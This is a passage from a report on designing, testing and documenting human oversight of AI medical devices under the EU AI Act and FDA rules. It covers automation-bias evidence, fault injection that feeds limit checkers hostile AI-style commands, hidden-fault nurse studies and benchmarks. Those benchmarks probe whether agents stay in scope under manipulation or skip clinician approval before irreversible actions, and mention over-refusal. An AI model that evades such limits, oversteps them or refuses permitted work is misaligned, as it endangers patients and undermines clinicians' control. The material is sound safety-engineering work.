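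Their own figures on wrong advice don't really support that. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those that came with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate in the reasoning format, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, following its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, perhaps because a list looks as if somebody has already weighed the alternatives.

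*Trusting the Tool* cites work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. If so, a useful explanation would be one a clinician can test in a few seconds, such as an outline around the suspicious area or the exact sentence in a guideline. Citations need particular care, because the physicians in Chanda's study thought that only 61% of the displayed sources supported the AI's answer. A manufacturer could screen out many of the unsupportive sources before anyone sees them.

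Selective display means showing the AI's output only when it is likely to help. None of these trials tested it separately, but the mammography results suggest how it could go wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the British team advises vendors to set thresholds so that the software misses as little as possible, because readers can dismiss false alarms. The team also advises doing this without adding marks, but a more sensitive setting generally marks more places. Readers took 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

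If a device hides uncertain output, clinicians may take an unmarked image to mean that nothing is wrong, as they may with the empty list of a crashed device. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little. Images that the AI hasn't assessed therefore need their own label. In the Scottish screening study, the AI did not assess 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria.

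A second reader helps most when they haven't seen the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that agreement between British readers depended on who was more experienced and who read first, so the readings weren't fully independent, though screening results did not suffer. A second reader who can see both the AI's mark and a colleague's agreement with it faces even more pressure to agree. Hiding both until the second reader has answered has little downside.

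Forced justification has the least evidence of all. Sánchez supports having clinicians record why they accept or reject a recommendation, which would at least make disagreements visible afterwards, but cites no trial of whether this improves decisions. If the software requires a reason only for an override, accepting becomes quicker, which encourages automation bias. It would be fairer to require reasons for both accepting and overriding, but only on a sample of cases or the most serious ones, so that clinicians don't start answering without thinking.

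### The objection that oversight shifts blame

If clinicians catch fewer than half of an AI's errors, requiring them to oversee it may protect the manufacturer legally more than it protects patients. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this argument about government algorithms in 2021. He wrote that people are bad at the oversight policies require of them, and that requiring it makes faulty systems seem legitimate while letting vendors and agencies escape responsibility. In the worked example, the clinician fails to catch 12 wrong outputs. The manufacturer could have predicted roughly that number from a reader study, but each missed error would look like an individual doctor's mistake.

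Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, which means more scans for patients who probably don't need them.

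Some failures are also impossible for an individual clinician to notice. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases and was wrong in 88% of its alerts when outside researchers checked it. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the pattern.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice after the fact as the best one possible. They propose testing oversight by having overseers use the system and measuring whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. They acknowledge that such studies are expensive and that results from one setting may not apply to another, so they suggest combining the studies with checklists.

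That reply works only if the results have consequences for the manufacturer. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to make effective oversight possible, so a reader study in which clinicians catch 8 of 20 errors is evidence about the product as much as about the clinicians. A company with such a result should state the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides in its risk file, rather than list "the physician reviews the output" as though the review caught every error. It should also reduce the remaining risk some other way.

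Sometimes it is more honest to drop the clinician's check. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. In a trial with 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it met the targets set in advance for the FDA. Because no specialist has signed off on the result, a missed case is much harder to blame on anyone but the company that made the system.

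## Testing whether oversight works before release

A manufacturer that relies on human oversight claims that the AI can't break its built-in limits, that the device obeys its operator, and that operators step in when they should and only then. Each claim needs its own test. For example, a pump may stop within a tenth of a second of every button press, but that doesn't help if nobody on the ward notices the fault.

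Engineers can test the limits and controls on a bench thousands of times overnight. Testing operators takes hours of people's time and gives much less precise results.

### Attacking the limits

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error to see whether the device and its operator handle it. For built-in limits, the most useful error to introduce is a hostile AI. The limit checker should enforce the limits whatever the AI proposes, so testers can replace the real model with a small program that sends the worst commands they can think of. In the earlier insulin example, the ceiling is 40 units and the dose can increase by at most 4 units every 3 days. The program might propose 500 units, ask for 1 more unit every hour, send the same permitted increase twice, or attach next week's date to today's request.

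Testers should also send malformed commands. Most programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any check of whether it is larger or smaller than another value returns "false". A checker that blocks doses greater than 40 would therefore let this value through, while one that allows only doses of 40 or less would block it. Both rules treat ordinary doses the same way, so testing with those doses would not reveal the difference.

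Next, testers damage the checker itself. They change a stored limit from 40 to 400, stop the clock, fill up the log, or cut the power for a few milliseconds. Each time, the device should either keep its limits intact or detect the fault and enter its fallback mode. Combinations of faults are harder to cover because 40 single faults make 780 pairs. A sensible starting point is pairs in which one fault is silent, such as a corrupted limit.

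### What a formal proof adds

Testers can try only a sample of the possible command sequences. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by computer, that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the insulin checker never lets the dose exceed 40 units, and that increases are never larger than 4 units or less than three days apart. The starting dose of 20 units obeys these rules. The engineer then shows that if the rules hold before a command, they still hold after the checker processes it, whatever the command is. The rules therefore hold after any sequence of commands.

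A checker can be simple enough for a computer to test every possible case. If the checker stores two whole numbers, the dose from 0 to 40 and the hours since the last increase from 0 to 72, and a proposal can take 65,536 values, there are about 196 million combinations. A computer testing a million combinations a second would finish in a little over three minutes. A neural network usually has far too many possible inputs to test this way, which is another reason to put the limits in a separate, simple component.

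A proof shows that the code follows the rule, but the rule may be wrong. One of the earlier insulin rules allowed an increase for a patient who had stopped testing their blood, and a proof would have confirmed that the checker applied that rule correctly. The proof also assumes that the clock is right and that the motor delivers the commanded dose, so fault injection is still necessary.

FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers mathematical analysis of how stable and robust the control algorithm is, and FDA asks manufacturers to explain how simplifying assumptions affect the results. The guidance does not call for a proof of the limit checker, but the same explanation would be good practice in such a proof.

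### Simulated patients and real pumps

A device can stay within every limit and still treat the patient badly. Manufacturers use simulation to find out how it behaves across many kinds of patient. In what FDA calls entirely virtual testing, the patient, sensor, algorithm and pump are all computer models. Testers can run every combination of 1,000 virtual patients, 50 disturbances, such as bleeding or a second drug, and 10 device faults, for a total of 500,000 runs, far more than any trial on people or animals could include.

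A large number of simulated runs can give false confidence. If testers drew the cases at random and none of the 500,000 runs ends in harm, the true rate of harm among such simulated patients is probably below 1 in 160,000. But if the model leaves out how liver failure slows the removal of a drug, the result is no evidence about patients with liver failure.

FDA generally expects the final evaluation to use a different patient model from the one engineers used to design the algorithm, because otherwise the test repeats the assumptions that shaped the design. FDA also recommends comparing the model's predictions with experimental or clinical data that were not used to build it.

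Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient. For example, a pump pushes liquid into a measuring vessel. A computer reads the flow, calculates how it would change the patient's blood pressure, and sends a matching signal to the pump's sensor socket. The pump responds as if a patient were attached, and testers can pull out the sensor cable, block the tube or run down the battery. These tests can reveal problems that a virtual pump would not show, such as a motor that takes four seconds to start.

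The test equipment has its own delays. If the flow meter needs two seconds to register a change, it can't show that the pump stops within one second. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to measure the equipment's accuracy and delays and account for them in the analysis.

The guidance lists conditions the device should withstand, including sensor noise and dropout, actuator failure, worst-case delivery rates and a change in the patient's other treatment. FDA also suggests checking that the device meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable settings. Five settings with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, too many to test on a real pump running in real time. The manufacturer can simulate all of them, then repeat the worst few hundred on the hardware.

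### Does the device obey when it is broken?

Testing a stop button on a working device doesn't show whether the button will work during a fault, so testers should also press it while the main software is frozen. They can freeze the software by halting its processor or trapping the program in an endless loop. They should repeat the test with the network cut, with the touchscreen dead and during a restart. Each time, they should measure the pump's output, because the screen may show "stopped" while the motor is still turning.

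A slow network can be more dangerous than one that has failed, because it can deliver an old command after the nurse has taken over. Suppose the dosing software runs on a hospital server and sends a command to raise the rate to 12 millilitres an hour, but the network delays it by 90 seconds. During the delay, the nurse ends automatic control and sets the rate to 6. The pump should reject the old command when it arrives. Testers can reproduce this by capturing a command, pressing stop and then releasing the command.

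Testers should also look for commands that the device accepts and later undoes. After an operator lowers a target, testers can leave the device running for a day, restart it, update it and reconnect it to the server, checking after each step that the new target is still set.

Pressing the button thousands of times at the same point in the program's cycle could miss a fault that depends on timing. One of the Therac-25's faults, for example, appeared only on every 256th pass. If testers press at random moments, each press has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting such a fault, so 299 presses have about a 69% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 766 presses, which a machine can do overnight.

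### Choosing the tasks and the people

A bench test cannot show whether a nurse will notice that something is wrong. If a device's instructions tell users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, FDA wants human factors test results showing that relying on users to do so is an adequate safeguard.

In human factors validation, representative users perform the safety-critical tasks with the final device under realistic conditions. The main American reference is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised it on 3 August 2026, mostly to update definitions and terminology. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's expectations for validation tests did not fundamentally change.

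A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. FDA gives more weight to the severity of the harm than to its probability, because it is very hard to predict how often people will make a mistake until they have been watched using the device. For a closed-loop pump that controls blood pressure, the critical tasks include ending automatic control, setting a manual rate and entering any drugs given during an interruption. Noticing that a normal-looking reading is false is also a critical task, but a manufacturer that compiled its list from the pump's buttons would miss it because it doesn't involve a button.

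In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses and anaesthetists do different things with the pump, the test needs at least 30 people. The manufacturer's employees should not take part except in rare cases.

Participants should get the same training as real users, or none if real users would get none. People forget their training, so FDA wants a gap between training and testing. It accepts an hour in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. A real fault may come months after training, so an hour seems far too short for testing oversight.

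FDA says training for closed-loop devices should cover which modes the device can enter by itself, how to leave automatic mode, and how to recognise when the device is nearing the limits of what it can control. If trainees have also practised with simulated failures, as the agency suggests, the test should include a fault they haven't met, because a good result may otherwise show only that they remember the exercise.

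Test conditions matter as much as training. The FDA suggests adding dim lighting, several alarms, distractions and other tasks where these could affect how people use the device. It does not accept "thinking aloud", in which participants describe their thoughts as they work, because people don't do that in normal use. Thinking aloud is also unsuitable for testing oversight because someone who has to comment on a display is bound to keep looking at it.

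### Hiding the fault

People who know they are in a test expect something to go wrong. Testers can reduce this effect by giving each nurse four simulated patients and plenty of ordinary work for three hours, and by introducing one fault at a random time in the last two hours. The fault-free first hour gives the nurse time to start trusting the pump. A twenty-minute session is probably too short for complacency to develop.

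Only the first hidden fault gives a fair result, because afterwards the nurse will be watching for more. Fifteen nurses working three hours each therefore provide 45 hours of observation but only 15 usable responses to a fault. Participants should know beforehand that the equipment may malfunction, but not how or when, and the testers should explain everything at the end.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests building a "forced error" mode into the product, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can test whether staff trust it too much. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor must spot the error and enter the right dose. AESIA's guide is not legally binding.

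AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because in real use it could cause a real error. The manufacturer therefore has to make sure nobody can switch it on while the device is treating a patient, perhaps by leaving it out of the clinical software. The test also needs to mix the wrong outputs with many correct ones, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

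Simulation may not reveal every mistake people make with automation, so FDA says that testing in a clinical setting may be necessary. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when real faults occur and the device enters fallback mode. It would be unethical to give a real patient a dangerous dose to see whether the nurse notices, so a clinical study has to wait for faults to happen, and there may be very few. FDA also cautions that people in clinical studies usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. Testing with hidden faults in a simulator and observing use on real wards each make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

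### What small groups can establish

Suppose all 15 nurses in a test catch the fault. The true failure rate could still be fairly high. If each nurse independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* nurses fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Participants, none of whom fails | Highest compatible failure rate |
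|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all 15 nurses notice the fault, nearly one nurse in five might still miss it in practice. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, 59 nurses must all notice the fault, and to show that it is below 1%, 299 must. If 12 of the 15 notice it, the observed detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

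FDA accepts groups of 15 because human factors validation is meant to find the parts of a design that cause mistakes. The agency says it is not meant to measure how often an error occurs or to meet a numerical target. IEC 62366-2, a guide to the international usability standard, also describes 15 people per user group as likely to be enough for validation, and five to eight for early design tests, according to Outsourced Pharma (2019).

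Small user tests are likely to reveal common design flaws but often miss rare ones. In a test with 15 people, a flaw that affects a quarter of users has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. The chance falls to 79% if the flaw affects one user in ten, and to 14% if it affects one in a hundred.

FDA supports its choice with a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86% but sometimes found only 55%. These percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 people ran into. Faulkner also did not test a medical device that runs for weeks without incident before failing.

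The interviews after the test can be as valuable as the observations. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They later explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no mistake report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen without needing to know the exact error rate, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

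In another of the agency's examples, a device times out and returns to its previous settings while the user believes the new ones are in effect. This is a simple case of a device undoing its operator's command, and a test with 15 people could easily reveal it.

A small test is misleading when the manufacturer treats its result as a rate. For example, 15 successes do not support an assumption in the risk file that nurses will catch 95% of faults. The manufacturer needs either a separate, larger study or a design that stays safe even if nurses miss far more than 5% of faults.

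### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Testers have to count needless interventions as well as missed faults, because a nurse who took over from the pump every ten minutes would catch nearly every fault but make the pump useless. *Signal detection theory*, which comes from research on perception, distinguishes between how well people can tell a fault from normal operation and how readily they act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this theory to monitoring AI systems.

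A hit is an intervention when there is a fault. A false alarm, in this sense, is an intervention when there is none. (It has nothing to do with the device's own alarms.) The usual measure of how well someone tells the two situations apart is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A person who is only guessing has a *d′* of 0.

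Suppose nurses take over in 80% of sessions with a fault and 20% of sessions without one, which gives a *d′* of 1.68. The manufacturer then adds the instruction "if in doubt, take over", and the figures rise to 93% and 42%. The hit rate is higher, but *d′* is still 1.68 because the nurses are no better at recognising a fault. They have only lowered their threshold for acting. A clearer display that raised hits to 93% and left false alarms at 20% would improve recognition, increasing *d′* to 2.32.

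Lowering the threshold can still be right. If missing a fault does *L* units of harm and intervening needlessly does *K*, an operator should intervene when the probability of a fault is above *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*). If a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The nurses would then be acting correctly even though most of their takeovers may be unnecessary. Needlessly stopping a robot halfway through closing a clip might do as much harm as missing a fault, in which case the threshold would be 50%.

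The fault rate in a test also affects its result. If half the sessions contain a fault, participants may start to expect one and intervene on weaker evidence than they would on a ward, where months may pass between faults. They will then catch a larger share of faults in the test than they would on the ward.

When a nurse misses a fault, the testers need to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring, and notes that poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in attention or training can all get in the way. If the nurse never saw the arm-cuff reading that contradicted the pump, moving it next to the pump's own reading may help. But making the number more prominent probably won't be enough if the nurse saw it and trusted the pump anyway.

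### Checklists or experiments

Regulators could check for oversight more cheaply with checklists than with experiments. Langer and colleagues compare the two methods in their 2025 paper on testing compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the device has a stop button and that the overseer has been suitably trained and told about the tendency to trust AI too much.

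Checklists are quick and familiar to auditors, but a device can pass every item without anyone showing that oversight works. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because it could always specify more details, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. How often auditors should repeat the checklist is also unclear.

Experiments directly measure whether overseers catch a system's errors. Researchers can also compare several designs to see which supports oversight best. But experiments are expensive, and their results may not hold in other settings. Manufacturers would also have to decide whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that the work needs specialists and that reliable conclusions often require several studies.

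Some requirements, such as fairness or an overseer "understanding" an AI's limitations, are hard to test by either method because people disagree on the right answer. Closed-loop devices are easier in this respect because the testers introduce the fault themselves, so they know what went wrong, when it happened and what the nurse should have done.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. That rule seems wrong for a device that can kill. A pump with a stop button and a trained nurse would clearly pass the checklist, so the manufacturer would not run an experiment and would never learn that nurses don't notice the fault. It would be safer to base the decision on the severity of the possible harm and require an experiment wherever the device relies on a person to prevent serious injury.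 A checklist would still be enough to confirm that the instructions exist.

A European standard covering human oversight, prEN 18229-1, may eventually settle some of this. It was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

### A test plan for a blood-pressure pump

This plan is for the closed-loop noradrenaline pump from the earlier examples. "Stopping" the pump means ending automatic control and holding a fixed rate. In the hidden-fault study, the arterial sensor slips, so the pump shows 65 mmHg when the true pressure is about 50, and only an arm-cuff reading on a separate monitor reveals the problem. The figures are illustrative.

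| Claim | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't break the limits | Formal proof of the limit checker | Covers every limit in the risk file, with all assumptions listed |
| The AI can't break the limits | One million hostile commands to the real pump, then every single fault and 50 chosen pairs of faults in the checker | Measured delivery never exceeds the maximum rate or running total |
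| The fallback mode is safe | 2,000 simulated patients lose their sensor signal; the worst 200 cases repeated on real hardware | Pressure stays between 55 and 90 mmHg for 20 minutes in at least 99% of cases; engineers explain every exception |
| The device obeys | 766 stop commands at random moments in each of four conditions: normal, main software frozen, network cut, delayed command waiting | Automatic control ends within 1 second every time and never restarts by itself |
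| Users can do the critical tasks | Human factors validation with 15 nurses and 15 anaesthetists | No serious error remains that a practical design change could prevent |
| Operators intervene when they should | 60 other nurses, one hidden fault each | At least 54 take over correctly within 10 minutes |
| Operators intervene only when they should | The same 60 nurses during the two hours before the fault | No more than 6 take over needlessly |
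| Oversight works on real wards | Supervised use with 40 patients | Someone answers every fallback alarm while the fallback is still safe |

With 54 successes out of 60, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that more than 80% of nurses would catch this fault in time under similar conditions. Because it can't assume a higher rate, the pump needs another safeguard, such as an automatic comparison with the cuff, for the one nurse in five who might miss the fault. Even if the true rate is 90%, the pump will pass the test only about 61% of the time, so a manufacturer that wants better odds has to recruit more nurses or improve the display first.

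Before anyone runs a test, the manufacturer should write down the pass criteria and what will happen if the pump fails the test. Otherwise, if 52 nurses catch the fault, the manufacturer may be tempted to decide that 52 is enough, or that two of the misses don't count because the room was noisy. Repeating the study until the pump passes is also unsound, because a pump with a true catch rate of only 80% has about a 3% chance of passing a single study but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five. The plan should therefore allow a repeat only after a design change, and with 60 nurses who haven't seen the fault before.

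## Assembling the evidence regulators expect

A regulator can't judge a test result without knowing which hazard it relates to. Manufacturers therefore keep a risk management file in which each row lists one hazard, its cause, the measure meant to control it, the test of that measure and the risk that remains. ISO 14971 calls for this kind of traceability. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain recognise the standard, so manufacturers can use the same rows in all three markets.

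### Two completed rows

The examples below use the blood-pressure pump and the insulin software from earlier sections. All the figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Stop control on the blood-pressure pump | Dose limit in the insulin software |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump keeps adjusting noradrenaline in response to a false pressure reading | The AI proposes a dose that would cause severe low glucose |
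| Oversight measure | A stop button wired to the limit checker; the pump then holds a fixed rate | The limit checker allows at most 4 more units every 3 days, and never more than 40 units |
| Who has to act | A nurse, within 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Test | 766 stop commands in each of four conditions; 60 nurses, one hidden fault each | Formal proof; one million hostile commands; every single fault in the checker and 50 pairs of faults |
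| Result | Every command worked within 0.6 seconds; 54 of 60 nurses took over in time | In the first run, a power dip during a clock reset allowed an increase a day early; after a repair, the full test found no breach |
| Remaining risk | As many as one nurse in five may not take over in time | A dose within the limits can still be wrong, for example for a patient with kidney disease |
| Further measure | Automatic comparison with an arm cuff | A clinician checks kidney function before treatment starts |

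The first row still ends with a large risk, even though the stop button passed every test. The nurse study belongs in that row with the button tests. If the manufacturer filed it under "training" instead, the stop control would look perfect.

The insulin row includes a failed test, and the manufacturer should leave it in. A reviewer who sees the failure, the repair and the full retest has more reason to believe the final result than one who sees only a pass. The row should also identify the software version that passed, because the result may not hold for the next version.

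Estimating the remaining risk is harder than it looks. Suppose the pump's arterial sensor slips once in every 2,000 days of treatment. If nurses miss one slip in five, a fault goes uncorrected about once in 10,000 days. If an automatic comparison with a cuff reading catches 95% of slips, it would seem to reduce this to once in 200,000 days.

That calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. But the nurse also needs the cuff reading to discover the fault. If the comparison fails only when the cuff is disconnected, the nurse will miss the same faults, and the true figure is once in 40,000 days. A file that includes this kind of multiplication of probabilities should list what the safeguards have in common.

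### The European technical file

The manufacturer needs only one set of technical documentation for both the AI Act and the device regulations, under Article 11 of the Act, which MDCG cites in its answer to question 12. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to build the Act's testing and reporting into their existing procedures.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. The manufacturer must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, including the technical means of helping deployers interpret the output. It must describe how people monitor and control the system and what unintended outcomes it can foresee. It must also supply signed and dated test reports and the metrics it used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so a file that reports only the algorithm's accuracy looks incomplete.

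Most of this evidence fits into the usual parts of a device file. The list of functions and who prevails in each conflict belongs in the design description, and the rows above go into the risk management section. Reports from bench tests and nurse studies go under verification and validation.

According to MDCG's answer to question 17, on usability, manufacturers must eliminate or reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of what users know and whether training would help. They must document the process and its outcomes. A manufacturer that already runs human factors validation will have much of this documentation, though an ordinary usability test may not include a fault for the operator to notice.

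MDCG goes further in Question 24, where it says the Act adds a requirement to validate human oversight, along with transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers may choose their own methods. Describing an oversight measure, such as with a drawing of a stop button, doesn't validate it, so the file needs some evidence that people can use the measure to prevent harm. MDCG doesn't specify how much evidence is needed or how often the operator has to succeed.

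### What the notified body checks

A notified body checks compliance with the AI Act as part of its ordinary device assessment. For most AI devices, this means auditing the manufacturer's quality management system, reviewing technical documentation and carrying out inspections. Under the parts of the Act's Annex VII that MDCG lists as also applying, the notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself where appropriate. Few assessors are likely to set up a simulated ward, so a manufacturer with a weak nurse study will probably be asked to repeat it.

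The notified body may not read every file before it issues a certificate. In its answer to question 13, MDCG confirms that the existing sampling rules still apply. The body must assess at least one representative device in each category for Class IIa, and at least one in each generic group for Class IIb. A company with six similar Class IIa imaging products might therefore get its certificate after an assessor has read only one file. Sampling does not apply to closed-loop devices in Class III. Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns imaging software, which is more likely to fall in the sampled classes.

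Notified bodies have also published some of their questions. In 2024 Team-NB, their European association, adopted a questionnaire on AI in medical devices that its German members had developed. It covers the manufacturer's process from staff competence and intended purpose, through data and model development, to monitoring after release. On oversight, a manufacturer should be ready to explain who supervises the device, what that person can see, how long they have to act and how often they succeeded in tests.

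### The Spanish supervisor's reading

AESIA's non-binding guide is the most detailed official interpretation of Article 14 so far. It lists 32 documents that can help show compliance. The manufacturer writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and they share one on biometric identification, which rarely applies to medical devices. The first 24 apply the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and cybersecurity, to oversight. The other eight deal with oversight more directly and describe, for example, the forced-error mode, the chosen level of autonomy and the mechanism for interrupting the system.

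The 32 documents are requirements, manuals and descriptions of governance, and none is a test result. A manufacturer could complete its share of the list without measuring whether a doctor notices a wrong dose. AESIA does suggest analysing how people respond to forced errors, and the results would be more useful to a reviewer than the manual for the feature.

AESIA distinguishes "human in the loop" oversight, where a person approves each action beforehand, from "human on the loop" oversight, where a person supervises afterwards. It usually recommends human in the loop for high-risk systems. In its insulin pump example, a doctor validates or adjusts every proposed dose before the patient receives it.

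This advice doesn't work for a closed-loop pump, which adjusts insulin every five minutes. No doctor could approve all 288 decisions a day. Article 14 requires only that oversight match the device's risks, autonomy and context. A manufacturer that departs from AESIA's recommendation should explain in the file why approval isn't feasible and which limits replace it. "Human on the loop" doesn't adequately describe the alternative, because AESIA defines the term by the ability to reverse an action later, and insulin can't be removed once the pump has delivered it.

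AESIA also wants every system to have a mechanism that deactivates it immediately. For a noradrenaline pump, the file should make clear that the deactivation button immediately ends automatic control but does not stop the infusion.

AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or took and the action the responsible person finally chose. These records would take little effort to keep and would show how often operators disagree with the device. An investigator could also use them later to work out whether the operator or the device was right.

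AESIA leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer, but a hospital can safely choose only among the levels that the manufacturer of a medical device has tested. If the manufacturer validated a pump only with a nurse approving each change, its file contains no evidence of how the pump performs unattended.

### Standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards could eventually remove much of this uncertainty. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft in December 2025, but the postponement of the high-risk rules leaves more time to finish it.

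The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The Commission has consulted on a draft about which systems count as high-risk. MDCG's document refers to further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements and on what counts as a substantial modification. MDCG plans to wait for the general guidelines before working out how the data requirements apply to medical devices, so device manufacturers may wait longer than others.

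A company designing a pump for sale in August 2028 can't wait for all of this. It can use existing standards for risk management, usability and closed-loop control, and explain how the results satisfy Article 14. AESIA also references ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Following these documents gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but familiar methods will make the argument easier for an assessor to check.

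### What a submission to the FDA contains

American manufacturers send their evidence to a government agency, the FDA, instead of a private assessor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI-enabled devices have been Class II (moderate risk) and generally take the 510(k) route, as UpDoc did. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

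The human factors report describes the users, the places of use and the training. It summarises known problems with similar devices, identifies the critical tasks and reports the validation test. For a device that relies on oversight, the known problems are a good place to start, since they should include cases where users of earlier devices missed an alarm or misunderstood a change of mode.

FDA's 2023 guidance on device software sets two levels of documentation. A manufacturer should provide the higher level if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. FDA wants manufacturers to assess this risk before considering any risk controls, so a pump maker can't argue that its software needs less documentation because a nurse is watching.

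In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on what a submission for an AI device should contain and how to manage the software over its life. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that the agency received 46 comments. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA asked for a comprehensive revision, and MDMA wanted a second draft and another comment round. AdvaMed objected to a single approach for all types of AI. Draft guidance indicates FDA's thinking but doesn't settle what reviewers will accept, so a manufacturer should check which version is current before submitting.

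In 2021, FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. A reader study that reports only the software's accuracy doesn't follow this principle.

### The proposed benchmarks for generative AI

The evidence proposals in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper go further than its existing guidance, but the agency states that the paper is not meant to communicate what evidence it expects in future submissions. It also doesn't say whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. A manufacturer can use the ideas, but it can't cite the paper as a standard that its device has met.

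FDA starts from the premise that nobody can test a device that accepts open-ended questions on every question it might receive. Doctors aren't tested that way either, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. The manufacturer would first run a set of benchmarks, then confirm the results in conditions closer to clinical practice. Innolitics describes ten benchmark elements in four groups.

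| Group | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Safety (3 elements) | Recognising an emergency and escalating in time; staying within the permitted scope under manipulation; expressing uncertainty and deferring to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency (4) | Clinical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses and unit conversions; communication, including the risk of automation bias |
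| Generalisability (2) | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct (1) | Planning within safety limits; recognising errors in tools; pausing for a person before irreversible actions |

The tests would apply to the finished device as patients or clinicians use it, and a good score for the underlying language model wouldn't be enough. A device could fail by refusing too much or by going beyond its scope.

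The agentic element is the closest American counterpart to the EU's sentence about built-in limits. For an AI agent that can order tests and message patients, a benchmark might make the laboratory system return an error and check whether the agent detects it. It might also give the agent a reason to tell a patient to stop a medicine and check whether it asks a clinician first.

A good score on such a benchmark is still weaker evidence than a limit the agent can't change. If the agent pauses correctly in all 200 test cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. An agent that takes 1,000 irreversible actions a month might then skip the clinician 15 times. If the hospital's server blocks the message until a clinician approves it, the agent's failure to ask does no harm. The benchmark is most useful for what a server can't enforce, such as whether the agent gives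 the clinician an accurate reason for its request.

Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She adds that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set the requirements that determine its pass marks. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a manufacturer can't decide whether 95% is a good enough score for recognising emergencies until it knows how many of the remaining 5% a person would catch.

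### Five forms of clinical confirmation

FDA lists five ways to confirm benchmark results, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. It would not require a prospective study for every device. The last column lists what each approach could reveal about human oversight, which is a separate question from how well the software performs.

| Approach | What happens | What it could show about oversight |
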